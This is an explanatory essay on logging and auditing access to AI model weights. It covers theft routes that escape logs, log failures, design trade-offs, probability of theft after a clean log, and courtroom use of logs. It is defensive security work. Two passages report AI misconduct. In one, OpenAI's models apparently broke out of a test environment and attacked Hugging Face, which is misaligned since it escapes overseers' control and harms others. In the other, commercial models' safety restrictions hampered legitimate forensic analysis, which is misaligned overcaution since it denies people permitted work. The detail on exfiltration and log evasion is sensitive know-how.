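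Counting outgoing bytes is a partial substitute for a material balance. One stolen copy is 0.2 per cent of a day's routine loads. The IAEA expects the same percentage of uncertainty for a uranium enrichment plant, but a computer can count bytes exactly. The developer has to count them as they leave, though, and if the traffic records for that night are also missing, no later measurement can replace them.

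A gap in the records of access to weights becomes less important with time. Uranium-235 will still be usable in a weapon centuries from now, but a stolen model loses much of its value as better ones appear. While the model is still valuable, the developer has to treat a gap as a possible theft, although other records may let an investigator narrow down what happened. The developer should therefore record access with two independent systems, just as the IAEA uses two to monitor a canister it cannot reopen. If one fails, the other may still have evidence that someone copied the weights.

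## How weights could be taken without a true record

Two logs run by different people can both miss a theft if the thief uses a route that neither covers, or an identity that both accept. A developer can end up without a true record of a theft in five ways:

- No system makes a record of the access.
- The record is accurate but makes the theft look like ordinary work.
- The record disappears before the log service seals it.
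- An intruder controls the log service or its signing keys.
- The record expires, or nobody reads it.

Sealing and witnesses protect only entries that already exist, so a careful thief would rather leave none, or one that looks innocent.

### Copies outside the register

RAND lists "additional (less secure) copies" among 38 routes by which an attacker might reach a model's weights. The security team may know about such a copy but protect it badly, or may not know that it exists. RAND's examples involve other kinds of data:

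- An employee of the US Department of Veterans Affairs kept records on 17.5 million veterans and serving personnel on his laptop, which someone stole.
- Attackers took Uber's user data from backups that the company kept outside its main, better-protected systems.
- Several companies threw away hard drives without properly destroying the data on them.
- In 2017 a Heathrow Airport employee dropped an unencrypted USB stick in the street. It contained patrol details, camera locations and plans for protecting the Queen.

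A log on the main system could at best have recorded somebody making the copy, perhaps years earlier and for a good reason, but not who read it afterwards. A 2 TB weight file is much larger than most of these records, but it fits on one portable drive.

The main controls are encrypting every copy and regularly scanning for unregistered ones. Neither helps with a readable copy that the scan cannot reach, such as one on a disconnected drive.

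Emergency access creates a similar gap. Experts told RAND that even organisations with several layers of encryption may give a few people "break glass" access to all the keys, for administration, legal compliance or emergencies. For example, a developer might keep an offline key in a sealed envelope for use when the log is down, and the KMS would not record a custodian opening it. At SL5, RAND recommends removing every alternative way of recovering a key, so losing the key would mean losing the data permanently. A developer might accept that risk for a backup, but probably not for its only copy of a model.

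### Weights already in memory

Each of the 500 serving groups in the running example requests a key once a day, which the KMS logs, and then holds readable weights in memory until the next load. Anyone who can read that memory can copy the weights without requesting a key or opening a file, so neither the KMS nor the storage gateway records the copying.

LeftoverLocals, a flaw disclosed in January 2024, let a malicious program read other programs' data from a graphics processor's memory. RAND notes that such data might include model weights.

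The control is to run the model in a trusted execution environment (TEE). RAND adds that the key must exist only inside the TEE, that only audited and signed code may run there, and that this code may return nothing except the model's answers. Meeting these conditions keeps other programs and the machine's administrators from reaching the weights, but physical attacks on the TEE or flaws in the approved code could still expose them.

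A thief who reads the weights from memory still has to send them somewhere, so a count of outgoing bytes may be the only record of the theft. The developer should set its alarm well below 2 TB, the size of the example's file, because a thief may not need to send that much. Compressed to 4 bits per weight, the file is 500 GB, and RAND says that for some model designs a quarter of the weights might be enough to provide dangerous capabilities. Together, these reductions would leave 125 GB, which takes under three hours to send at 100 megabits per second. RAND advises developers to assume that the useful size is at most a tenth of the file's size.

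In principle, an attacker could also work out weights from a model's answers, without touching the file or the memory. Researchers have used this method to recover one part of several OpenAI models, the embedding matrices, which convert pieces of text into numbers. RAND's experts disagreed about whether anyone could recover a whole model, with opinions ranging from very easy to obviously infeasible. Only the query logs would contain any trace of the attempt.

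### Accurate entries that mislead

The gateway and the KMS record whose credentials came with a request, but those credentials may be stolen. RAND describes how attackers breached LastPass, the password manager company, through an employee's personal computer. They exploited a flaw in media software for which a fix had been available for more than two years, and recorded the employee's keystrokes to get a password. They then used the password to reach sensitive company material, and a log of that access would have named the employee.

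Attackers can also forge a login without stealing anyone's password. In the Storm-0558 attack on Microsoft's Outlook e-mail service, the attackers obtained a cryptographic key and used it to create false login tokens, which let them enter the accounts of dozens of organisations.

RAND requires a hardware security key for sensitive access at SL2 and above, which makes a stolen password much less useful. The key does not stop an attacker who can forge the token that a successful login produces. Remote attestation adds a separate check that an attacker cannot pass with a forged token alone.

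An insider passes all of these checks. RAND notes that recruiters for foreign intelligence services can hide whom they work for and invent a cause that suits the employee's beliefs. The employee may give a true work reason, which the gateway can verify, for a read that also serves somebody else. Other people may notice signs that the log does not record. RAND cites a US Department of Defense report on employees convicted of taking data, which found that in almost 40 per cent of cases somebody had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. In most cases, apparently nobody had, and the figure covers only people who were caught.

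Theft through an approved job can be even harder for reviewers to detect than theft by an approved person. If an intruder gets a malicious change into the serving software and two people approve the release, all 500 groups will attest correctly and load the weights at the usual times, so reviewers will find no unexplained load. At SL4, RAND recommends waiting at least 24 hours between proposing a change to the code that handles weights and approving it. Otherwise, an attacker who had taken over several employees' computers could propose and approve the change overnight. The delay gives honest colleagues time to object, but they still have to recognise the change as malicious. If they don't, the best remaining evidence is again the traffic leaving the machines.

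### Outages that could hide a theft

An intruder who takes control of a machine quickly enough can remove an entry before the machine seals it. A software fault can also destroy entries, which can hide a theft in progress even if the thief never tampers with the log.

Microsoft permanently lost some of its customers' security logs in September 2024. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft lost some customers’ cloud security logs*, some of the programs that upload log data began to malfunction at about 23:00 UTC on 2 September, after Microsoft introduced a fix for a different logging bug. Microsoft detected the problem on 5 September but took another two weeks to introduce a workaround, which was only partly effective. The affected records included sign-ins to Entra, Microsoft's login service, and alerts from its security products. Cybersecurity Dive quotes a Microsoft executive as saying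 the company had since reversed the change and told all affected customers.

Microsoft said no security compromise was involved, and neither article reports a theft during the gap. But Microsoft took at least 49 hours to detect the fault, and a cautious thief would need only 44 hours to copy the whole weight file in the example.

A log can also fail while it appears to be working. Zack Korman describes an example from July 2025 in Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*. He was testing Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, which can open company files to answer questions. When Copilot summarised a file, the audit log normally recorded which file it had opened. If the user asked Copilot not to link to the file in its summary, that record was missing. Korman noticed the fault by accident, so he thinks many customers' logs were wrong without anyone intending it.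 Another researcher had reported the same fault to Microsoft a year earlier.

Korman writes that nothing appeared in the log, but heise online's *AI assistant* describes an empty entry. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) likewise reports that the gap was in the entries' content. A program that only counts entries would not notice an empty one. Microsoft rated the fault "important" and fixed it in August 2025, but told Korman that it did not plan to inform customers.

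### Why silence has to raise an alarm

A log with no new entries looks the same whether nobody has read the weights or the logging has stopped. In the running example, a gap in the main file's log would be obvious because about 694 entries normally arrive every minute. But an old checkpoint may legitimately go unread for months.

Each machine that writes entries should therefore number them and send a heartbeat every minute, even if it has nothing to report. A heartbeat is a short signed message that includes the latest entry number. If the heartbeat gives 8,412 and the archive's last entry is 8,409, three entries are missing.

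The archive has to raise the alarm when heartbeats stop arriving, and the heartbeats have to travel by the same path as the log entries. In the 2024 failure, according to CISO2CISO, Microsoft's programs kept collecting log data but could not upload it, and new data overwrote the old once their local storage filled up. A check on whether the programs were running might have missed the failure.

The speed of the response to an alarm also matters. If the developer blocks a machine's outgoing connections after three missed heartbeats, a thief with a 10-gigabit-per-second connection has about three minutes and can send 225 GB. That is 11 per cent of the example's file, but more than the 125 GB that a reduced copy might take up. Limiting the machine to 1 gigabit per second reduces the amount to 22.5 GB. A false alarm would take one of the 500 serving groups out of service for a while, which is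 tolerable.

Heartbeats and numbering cannot reveal that an event never received a number, or that an entry arrived without the file's name. To find these faults, the developer has to perform known actions and check how they were logged. It could read a harmless test file through each route at random times every day and confirm that a correct and complete entry arrives each time.

Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) shows why the tests have to continue after a repair. Datadog, which sells security monitoring, tested Microsoft's tool for building AI agents in August 2025. It found that four kinds of administrative change left no record, although Microsoft's documentation listed them as logged. One of the four was switching off an agent's logging. Microsoft fixed all four by October. When Datadog tested again in November, records of two of them were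 missing, and logging of those two was still unreliable in March 2026. Microsoft's engineers said they could not reproduce the problem.

### A compromised log service

An intruder who controls the log service or its signing keys can forge receipts, rewrite past entries or show different versions of the log to different readers (a split view). Cosigned tree heads kept elsewhere expose rewrites and split views, but not an entry that was false from the start.

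### Entries that expire or go unread

Some victims of Storm-0558 could not read the relevant logs because Microsoft reserved them for customers with a premium account. Help Net Security writes that access to the logs might have led to earlier discovery. Microsoft later made them available to all US agencies that used its audit service and raised the default retention period from 90 to 180 days.

Even 180 days of records can be too little if a fault is disclosed late. Office 365 for IT Pros' *New Microsoft Defender Revelation Reopens Troubling Quality Questions* (2026) describes a fault that kept some Entra logins out of Defender for Cloud Apps, a Microsoft product that looks for suspicious activity, from 17 February to 17 November 2025. The records were still in Entra, so customers could in theory check them there. But Microsoft did not disclose the fault until 16 March 2026. By then, a customer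 that kept its login records for 180 days could check only the last two of the nine months.

Only some of the logins were missing, so the product never stopped showing them altogether. A developer can catch this kind of fault by comparing the number of entries its review software received with the number in the archive. A retention lock of several years keeps entries from expiring too soon. Neither measure helps if a reviewer sees the relevant entry and dismisses it.

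### Three designs compared

A developer might choose between these designs:

- **Cloud logs alone.** The storage service encrypts and decrypts the weights, and its logs stay in the same account as the weights, without a retention lock.
- **Logged key release.** The developer encrypts every registered copy, the KMS waits for a log receipt before it releases a key, and sealed entries go to write-once storage that other people administer.
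- **Full design.** This adds outside witnesses to logged key release. The log service and the model also run in TEEs, and only attested software can get a key.

In the table, "stopped" means the design blocks the failure, "exposed" means the failure can happen but leaves evidence, and "unaffected" means the design makes no difference.

| Failure | Cloud logs alone | Logged key release | Full design |
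|---|---|---|---|
| No record | Unaffected: a copy outside the store is readable and has no log | Exposed if the stray copy is encrypted, since opening it needs a key; unaffected if it is readable or the weights are in memory | Stopped for ordinary reads from memory; unaffected for a readable stray copy |
| Accurate but misleading record | Unaffected: the entry looks routine | Unaffected: the KMS releases the key and the archive preserves a routine entry | Stopped if the thief has only a stolen password; unaffected if the thief works through an approved job |
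| Record lost before sealing | Unaffected: the service does not wait for the log | Stopped for key releases; exposed for other records, by gaps in numbering | The same, but hardware can also secure some records before the read takes place |
| Log service compromised | Unaffected: the intruder can delete the files | Unaffected: a forged receipt can release a key with no entry, though archived entries survive | Exposed: a rewritten log conflicts with the cosigned tree heads |
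| Record expired or unread | Unaffected: nothing forces anyone to keep or read it | Stopped for expiry until the lock ends; unaffected if nobody reads it | The same, because witnesses do not review entries |

Witnesses and protective hardware help most when the developer cannot trust its own log service or the administrators of its serving machines. None of the designs affects a readable stray copy of the weights. A developer that already logs key releases should therefore search thoroughly for such copies before paying for the full design.

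### Whether better logs push attackers elsewhere

On an optimistic view, strong sealing removes the attacker's easiest option, copying the weights with administrator rights and then deleting the log. The attacker then has to send the data out slowly, recruit an insider or enter a building. RAND notes that physical attacks carry a higher risk of getting caught and often heavier penalties. It also says that even the most advanced states carry out their most highly resourced operations infrequently, which suggests that making theft require more resources would protect some targets.

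The pessimistic view is that a top state attacker will use whatever route no log covers. RAND provides evidence for this too. It says a capable attacker can anonymously hire local criminals to break in, at almost no risk to itself, and it rates eight of its 38 attack routes as probably infeasible for criminals and insiders but feasible for states. States may also know of methods that defenders have not considered. IBM had discovered a powerful way of attacking ciphers by 1974, and the US National Security Agency already knew of it, but outside researchers did not publish it until the late 1980s.

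RAND's ratings do not measure what attackers do after a developer improves its log. They are rounded averages of expert opinion in 2024, and they assume a victim with only SL1 protection unless the attack targets a particular defence. The experts also agreed much less about states than about weaker attackers.

The optimistic view also depends on the other routes being slow or risky, and sealing the log does not make them slower or riskier. Someone who finds a readable backup can copy it quickly and without a record. Limits on outgoing data would slow many thefts that leave no log entry, but RAND's experts disagreed about these limits too. Some thought they were extremely useful, while others thought they were ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work.

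The optimistic view is reasonable about criminals and most insiders, if the developer has found any stray copies of the weights and limits what can leave its machines. The most capable states have the resources to look for a route the developer has missed, so the pessimistic view is more convincing about them.

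## What the log can prove after a suspected theft

In the running example, group 212 loaded the weights twice on the night of 6 October 2026. Suppose that in April 2027 an intelligence agency tells the developer that a foreign group may have its model, but doesn't know how or when the group got it. The developer appoints an investigator, who has the sealed log, the cosigned tree heads and six questions:

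| Question | What an intact log establishes | What else the investigator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Did anyone open the weights? | When the gateway sent pieces and the KMS released keys | If there are no such entries, evidence that no unlogged route existed |
| Which identity opened them? | The credential that came with each request | Evidence of who was using that credential |
| On which machine? | The network address, and the hardware and software if the machine attested | Records of who could control or physically reach the machine |
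| How much did they read? | The pieces and bytes that the gateway sent | Traffic records, if someone may have copied the weights from memory |
| Did the weights leave? | Nothing directly | Counts of outgoing bytes, or a copy found elsewhere |
| Who was behind it? | Nothing beyond the credential | The attacker's own servers, intelligence or a confession |

The gateway's entries show that it sent group 212 all 2,000 encrypted pieces, and the KMS's entry shows that the group received the key. Together, these entries establish that the group's machines could decrypt the whole file at 03:10, but a log usually can't prove that they did.

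If the credential belongs to an engineer, the investigator still has to show who used it. *How Two New Rules for Self Authentication Will Save You Time and Money* (2016), an article on electronic evidence, describes a US case in which a defendant denied that a Facebook account in the name "Billy Button" was his. The court relied on his statement to police that the account was his, victims who had met him, and a phone found at his home. For an engineer, similar evidence might include door records, the laptop, and who had the hardware security key that night.

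Finding a copy of the weights on a seized server would prove that they had been stolen. The copy's hash would confirm which model it was, but not where the thief copied it from, because all 500 serving groups load identical weights.

Even a very detailed record of an attack may not identify the attacker. After the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, the company analysed more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions. According to SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack*, it concluded that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out the attack, but it did not know which model the agents used. The answer came from OpenAI, which said its own systems had broken out of a testing environment and carried out the attack, as O'Brien (2026) reports in *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue*.

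### The stolen Microsoft key

In the Storm-0558 attack of 2023, hackers forged logins with a stolen Microsoft key. The attack shows that what investigators can establish depends on which logs were kept. The fullest account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US body of officials and industry experts that reviewed major cyber incidents. It reports that the hackers, whom it links to the Chinese government, read the e-mail of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. They downloaded about 60,000 messages from the State Department alone.

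The State Department noticed first because it paid extra for a log called MailItemsAccessed, which records access to mailboxes. Its analysts had written an alert, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", for unusual patterns in it. On 16 June 2023 the alert went off several times. It had produced false alarms before, and the activity could have been normal, but the analysts investigated and contacted Microsoft the same day. Few of the other victims, if any, had bought the log, and the Board heard that few organisations analysed it in detail.

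The US cybersecurity agency CISA later imitated the attack and concluded that the hackers could not have avoided creating entries in MailItemsAccessed. Customers without the log could not reconstruct what had happened to them. Microsoft first gave the Commerce Department 21 June as the date the hackers entered its mailboxes, but audit logs it supplied later showed access on 6 June. The better logging that Microsoft turned on for Commerce recorded only new activity. British investigators spent their first two days collecting victims' devices, because Microsoft's early advice had led them to suspect that the hackers were stealing login tokens from phones.

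Nobody has established how the hackers got the key, which Microsoft created in 2016 and had meant to retire in March 2021. Microsoft drew up 46 hypotheses, including theft by an insider and a quantum computer that could break its cryptography. For each one, a team tried to show how the theft had happened, that the same method would no longer work, and that Microsoft would now detect such a theft.

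Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (September 2023) gave what the company considered the most probable explanation of how the hackers got the key. A signing system had crashed in April 2021 and saved a snapshot of its memory that contained the key. Staff moved the snapshot to a less protected network, where the hackers reached it through an engineer's account. Microsoft acknowledged that, because of its retention policies, it had no logs of the theft.

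In March 2024 Microsoft corrected this explanation, saying it had not found any snapshot that contained the key. It still thought it most likely that an operational error had let the key out and that the hackers had taken it through the engineer's account. The Cyber Safety Review Board found no direct evidence for this, and criticised Microsoft for leaving its earlier explanation uncorrected for four months after admitting the mistake to the Board. The Board also could not rule out that the hackers had taken other keys. A developer in the same position would not know whether the thief could still use the same route or which other models, if any, had been stolen through it.

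The Board recommends that cloud companies log all access to such keys and keep the entries for as long as a key is in use and at least two years afterwards, or ten years or more for some valuable logs. Under this rule, Microsoft would have kept its 2021 entries until at least mid-2025. If the developer in the example used a model for three years, it would keep the earliest entries for five. The piece-read records from those three years would take up about 549 GB, a little over a quarter the size of the weights.

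Disabling the stolen key also made malicious entries easy for Microsoft's investigators to recognise. Microsoft's own systems no longer signed with that key, so every further attempt to use it came from the hackers. A developer that suspects a leak can encrypt the weights again with a new data key, disable the old key, and keep logging requests for the old one. Any later request for it must come from a machine that missed the change or from someone with an old copy of the weights.

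### What a log with no suspicious entries is worth

Suppose the investigator examines the whole log and finds an innocent explanation for every load, including the one at 03:10. How reassuring this is depends on the chance that a theft would have left a record that someone recognised. If p is the probability of theft before anyone looked at the log, c is that chance, and there are no false alarms, then

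`P(theft, given a clean log) = p(1 − c) / (p(1 − c) + 1 − p)`

With p at 10 per cent, imagine 1,000 developers who receive the same warning. A hundred have lost their weights and 900 have not:

| c | Thefts that leave a clean log | All clean logs | Probability of theft after a clean log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1,000 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 50 | 950 | 5.3% |
| 0.8 | 20 | 920 | 2.2% |
| 0.95 | 5 | 905 | 0.55% |

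These figures are illustrative, because too few thefts of weights are public for anyone to measure p or c. The table shows why a clean log can be much stronger evidence at one company than at another. At c = 0.5, a clean log only about halves the estimated probability of theft, while at c = 0.95 it reduces it to roughly an eighteenth of its earlier value. Microsoft was near the top row when it looked for the theft of its key, because the logs that could have recorded a theft in 2021 no longer existed.

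A theft leaves a recognisable record only if three things go right, so c is roughly a product:

`c = a × b × r`

Here a is the chance that the thief uses a logged route, b is the chance that the record survives or its removal is detectable, and r is the chance that a reviewer recognises it. Each failure described in the previous section, such as a forgotten backup or an unread alert, lowers one of these probabilities.

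Suppose a is 0.6, b is 0.95 and r is 0.9. Then c is about 0.51, and the probability of theft after a clean log is 5.1 per cent. Perfect cryptography would raise b to 1 and reduce that probability only to 4.9 per cent. Raising a to 0.95 instead would reduce it to 2.0 per cent.

This comparison assumes the developer has already sealed the log well. If the thief could delete entries without trace, b might be 0.1, and sealing would be the most valuable improvement. But a developer can bring b close to 1 with inexpensive, well-understood tools. Deleting an entry then makes a check fail, so the log is no longer clean, but a thief who uses an unlogged route still leaves a log that passes every check. Most of the remaining doubt is therefore about whether the log covers every route and whether reviewers would recognise a theft.

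Developers can also easily overestimate coverage. A developer that logs 19 of its 20 storage locations might set a at 0.95, but that assumes the thief chooses a location at random. If half of capable thieves would know which location was unlogged, a falls to 0.475. The probability of theft after a clean log would then be 5.5 per cent, even with perfect sealing and perfect reviewers.

The assumption of no false alarms is also unrealistic. The example's reviewers might see an innocent but unexplained load every two days, so a month's log is clean only after they have traced each one. Closing a case without finding the cause lowers r.

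### Broken seals and missing hours

When a log fails a check, the investigator knows that it was damaged, but not whether the cause was tampering or a fault such as a flipped bit. Faults can also destroy only some of the entries from a period, so an investigator can't assume that a period is intact because it contains some entries. When a bug destroyed some of Microsoft's customer logs in September 2024, the company described the result as "partially incomplete log data", according to Cybersecurity Dive.

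Tree heads that outsiders have kept can show which entries are affected. Suppose witnesses cosigned one every minute, and the archived entries reproduce every tree head up to 03:10 but none after it. Everything logged by 03:10 is unchanged, and the damage begins within the next minute. Later tree heads fail too, because each one depends on all earlier entries. If the log service has kept the hashes inside its tree, the investigator can test later branches separately. A branch is intact if its entries produce its stored hash and that hash, combined with the other stored hashes, produces the top hash in a cosigned tree head. If every branch after 03:40 passes, the damage is confined to entries logged between 03:10 and 03:40.

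Each tree head also includes the number of entries in the log. Suppose the log grew by 22,833 entries between 03:10 and 03:40, but the archive has only 20,833 of them. One whole-file load produces 2,000 entries, the same number that are missing. If the missing entries were scattered among other groups' entries, somebody probably removed them deliberately, since a failing disk would more likely lose a continuous run. A bug that affected only group 212's entries could also explain the pattern. The investigator can look for the same load in the KMS log and the scheduler's records.

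With only one outside tree head a day, the damage could be anywhere in 24 hours, a period that contains 500 legitimate loads.

The tree heads do not show when the deletion happened. Someone could have removed October's entries in March. To narrow this down, the investigator needs to know when an auditor last recomputed the tree from the archive and got a result that matched the tree heads. A developer should therefore have an auditor recompute the tree regularly, and should keep a signed record of each result outside its own systems.

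If logging stopped completely, the length of the gap limits how much data a thief could have sent out during it. Suppose the developer caps total outgoing traffic from the machines with weights at 1 gigabit per second, and logging fails for ten minutes. At most 75 GB could have left in that time, less than the 125 GB that a compressed, partial copy of the example's weights might take up. But a thief could have saved a copy on another internal machine and sent it later, so the investigator also has to examine traffic from the following weeks.

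### Using the log in court

In US federal courts, whoever offers a record as evidence first has to show that it is what they claim. This used to require a witness, even when the other side had no real objection. Two rules that took effect in December 2017 allow a written certificate instead. Rule 902(13) covers records that an electronic system generated, if a qualified person certifies that the system produces accurate results. Rule 902(14) covers copies of data, which the certifier usually checks by comparing the copy's hash with the original's.

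*How Two New Rules for Self Authentication Will Save You Time and Money* gives the example of a company that wants to show that a hacker's network address repeatedly connected to its website. Under Rule 902(13), the company can submit the web server's log with an expert's certificate, and the expert need not testify about authenticity unless the other side disputes it in time. A developer could submit the gateway's entries the same way. Joseph notes in *Self Authentication of Electronic Evidence* that the rule does not require the foundation that courts demand for business records.

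The certificate proves only that the record is authentic. The committee notes in U.S. Courts' *Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules of Evidence* explain that the other side can still argue that the information is unreliable or that the defendant was not responsible for it. The other side may also need technical information about the system, and perhaps its own expert, to have a fair chance to challenge the record. A developer that wants to use its log in court should expect to explain how the log works.

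The hearsay rule generally excludes statements made outside court when a party offers them to prove that they are true. A time or byte count that the gateway generated is not hearsay, because no person stated it. But an engineer's typed reason for a read is a person's statement, and the other side can object to it even if the certificate covers the rest of the entry. The gateway should therefore keep typed text in a separate field. In a criminal trial, an expert who interprets the entries may have to appear in person, because the defendant has a constitutional right to confront witnesses.

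Neither rule requires hash chains, Merkle trees or witnesses, so a court might well admit an ordinary log. Cryptography helps when the parties dispute whether the log can be trusted. An accused engineer might claim that the developer invented the entries after the intelligence agency's warning. If outside witnesses cosigned a tree head covering those entries in October, the developer cannot have written them in April. The developer could still have logged false entries in October, but it would have needed a reason to frame the engineer six months before anyone suspected a theft.

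Investigators can also check the developer's clocks against the cosigned tree heads. The gateway recorded the read of piece 0417 at 03:10:14. If the 03:11 tree head covers the entry but the 03:10 tree head does not, the entry reached the log between those two times by the witnesses' clocks. The gateway's clock then cannot have been ten minutes slow, because the read would have happened after its entry was already in the log. It could have been ten minutes fast only if the entry took about ten minutes to reach the log.

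To put events from different machines in order, the investigator needs to know how far off each clock could be. Suppose the scheduler recorded group 212's restart at 03:09:00, 74 seconds before the read. If each clock could be off by up to 20 seconds, the restart must have come first. If each could be off by up to 40 seconds, the read might have come first, in which case the restart could not explain it. Each machine should regularly record its measured clock error so that the person who signs the certificate can state it.

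Investigators will probably use AI to search a log with a million new entries a day. Hugging Face did this in July 2026, but the commercial models it tried first had safety restrictions that hampered the analysis of the attacker's commands. It switched to GLM 5.2, an openly available model that it ran on its own machines, and advised others to have such a model ready before an incident. Running the model locally also keeps the attacker's data and any stolen credentials inside the company.

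The use of AI findings as evidence is less settled. A committee of the federal courts has proposed Rule 707 to cover AI output that a party offers without an expert. Most commenters thought the proposal's term "machine-generated" was too broad, according to Furman's *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026). In May 2026, the committee decided not to advance the proposal yet. Its redraft covers only the products of AI and would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system produced them reliably. According to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026), the earliest the rule could take effect is more than three years away. Until then, an investigator would do better to use an AI system's findings as leads and have a human expert present the log entries behind them.

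### Showing a regulator or insurer part of the log

A regulator may want to see what happened on group 212 without receiving every employee's activity for six months. The developer can send just the 2,000 entries for the extra load, with their Merkle proofs and a cosigned tree head, about 3 MB in total. If the developer labelled the tree by serving group, the proofs can also show that it left out none of the group's reads. The regulator should get the witnesses' public keys from the witnesses themselves, because a dishonest developer could supply false keys along with a false log.

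An insurer deciding whether a loss fell within the policy period could use the same package to check the date of the load, but it would need other evidence that the load was a theft. A developer with no entries from that period may be unable to support its claim, much as the nurse in *I v. Finland* lost in the Finnish courts because the hospital had kept no adequate record.

Showing that nothing suspicious happened is harder, because checking a small selection of entries cannot rule out suspicious ones among the rest. An independent examiner could read all six months of entries, about 91 GB, on the developer's premises and compare them with the restart and release records. The examiner would also recompute the tree and check it against a tree head that the regulator had obtained from a witness. The regulator would receive the number of loads, the number of unexplained loads and the length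 of every gap, but no employee's name. To say anything about c, the examiner also has to test coverage by searching for unregistered copies and trying to read a piece of the weights without leaving a record.

The developer's report should separate what the log entries establish from its theory of the theft. The Cyber Safety Review Board recommends that companies tell customers and the government what they don't know as well as what they know, and correct mistakes promptly. Microsoft's customers relied for six months on an explanation that no log supported, so they could not properly judge the risk of staying with its cloud.
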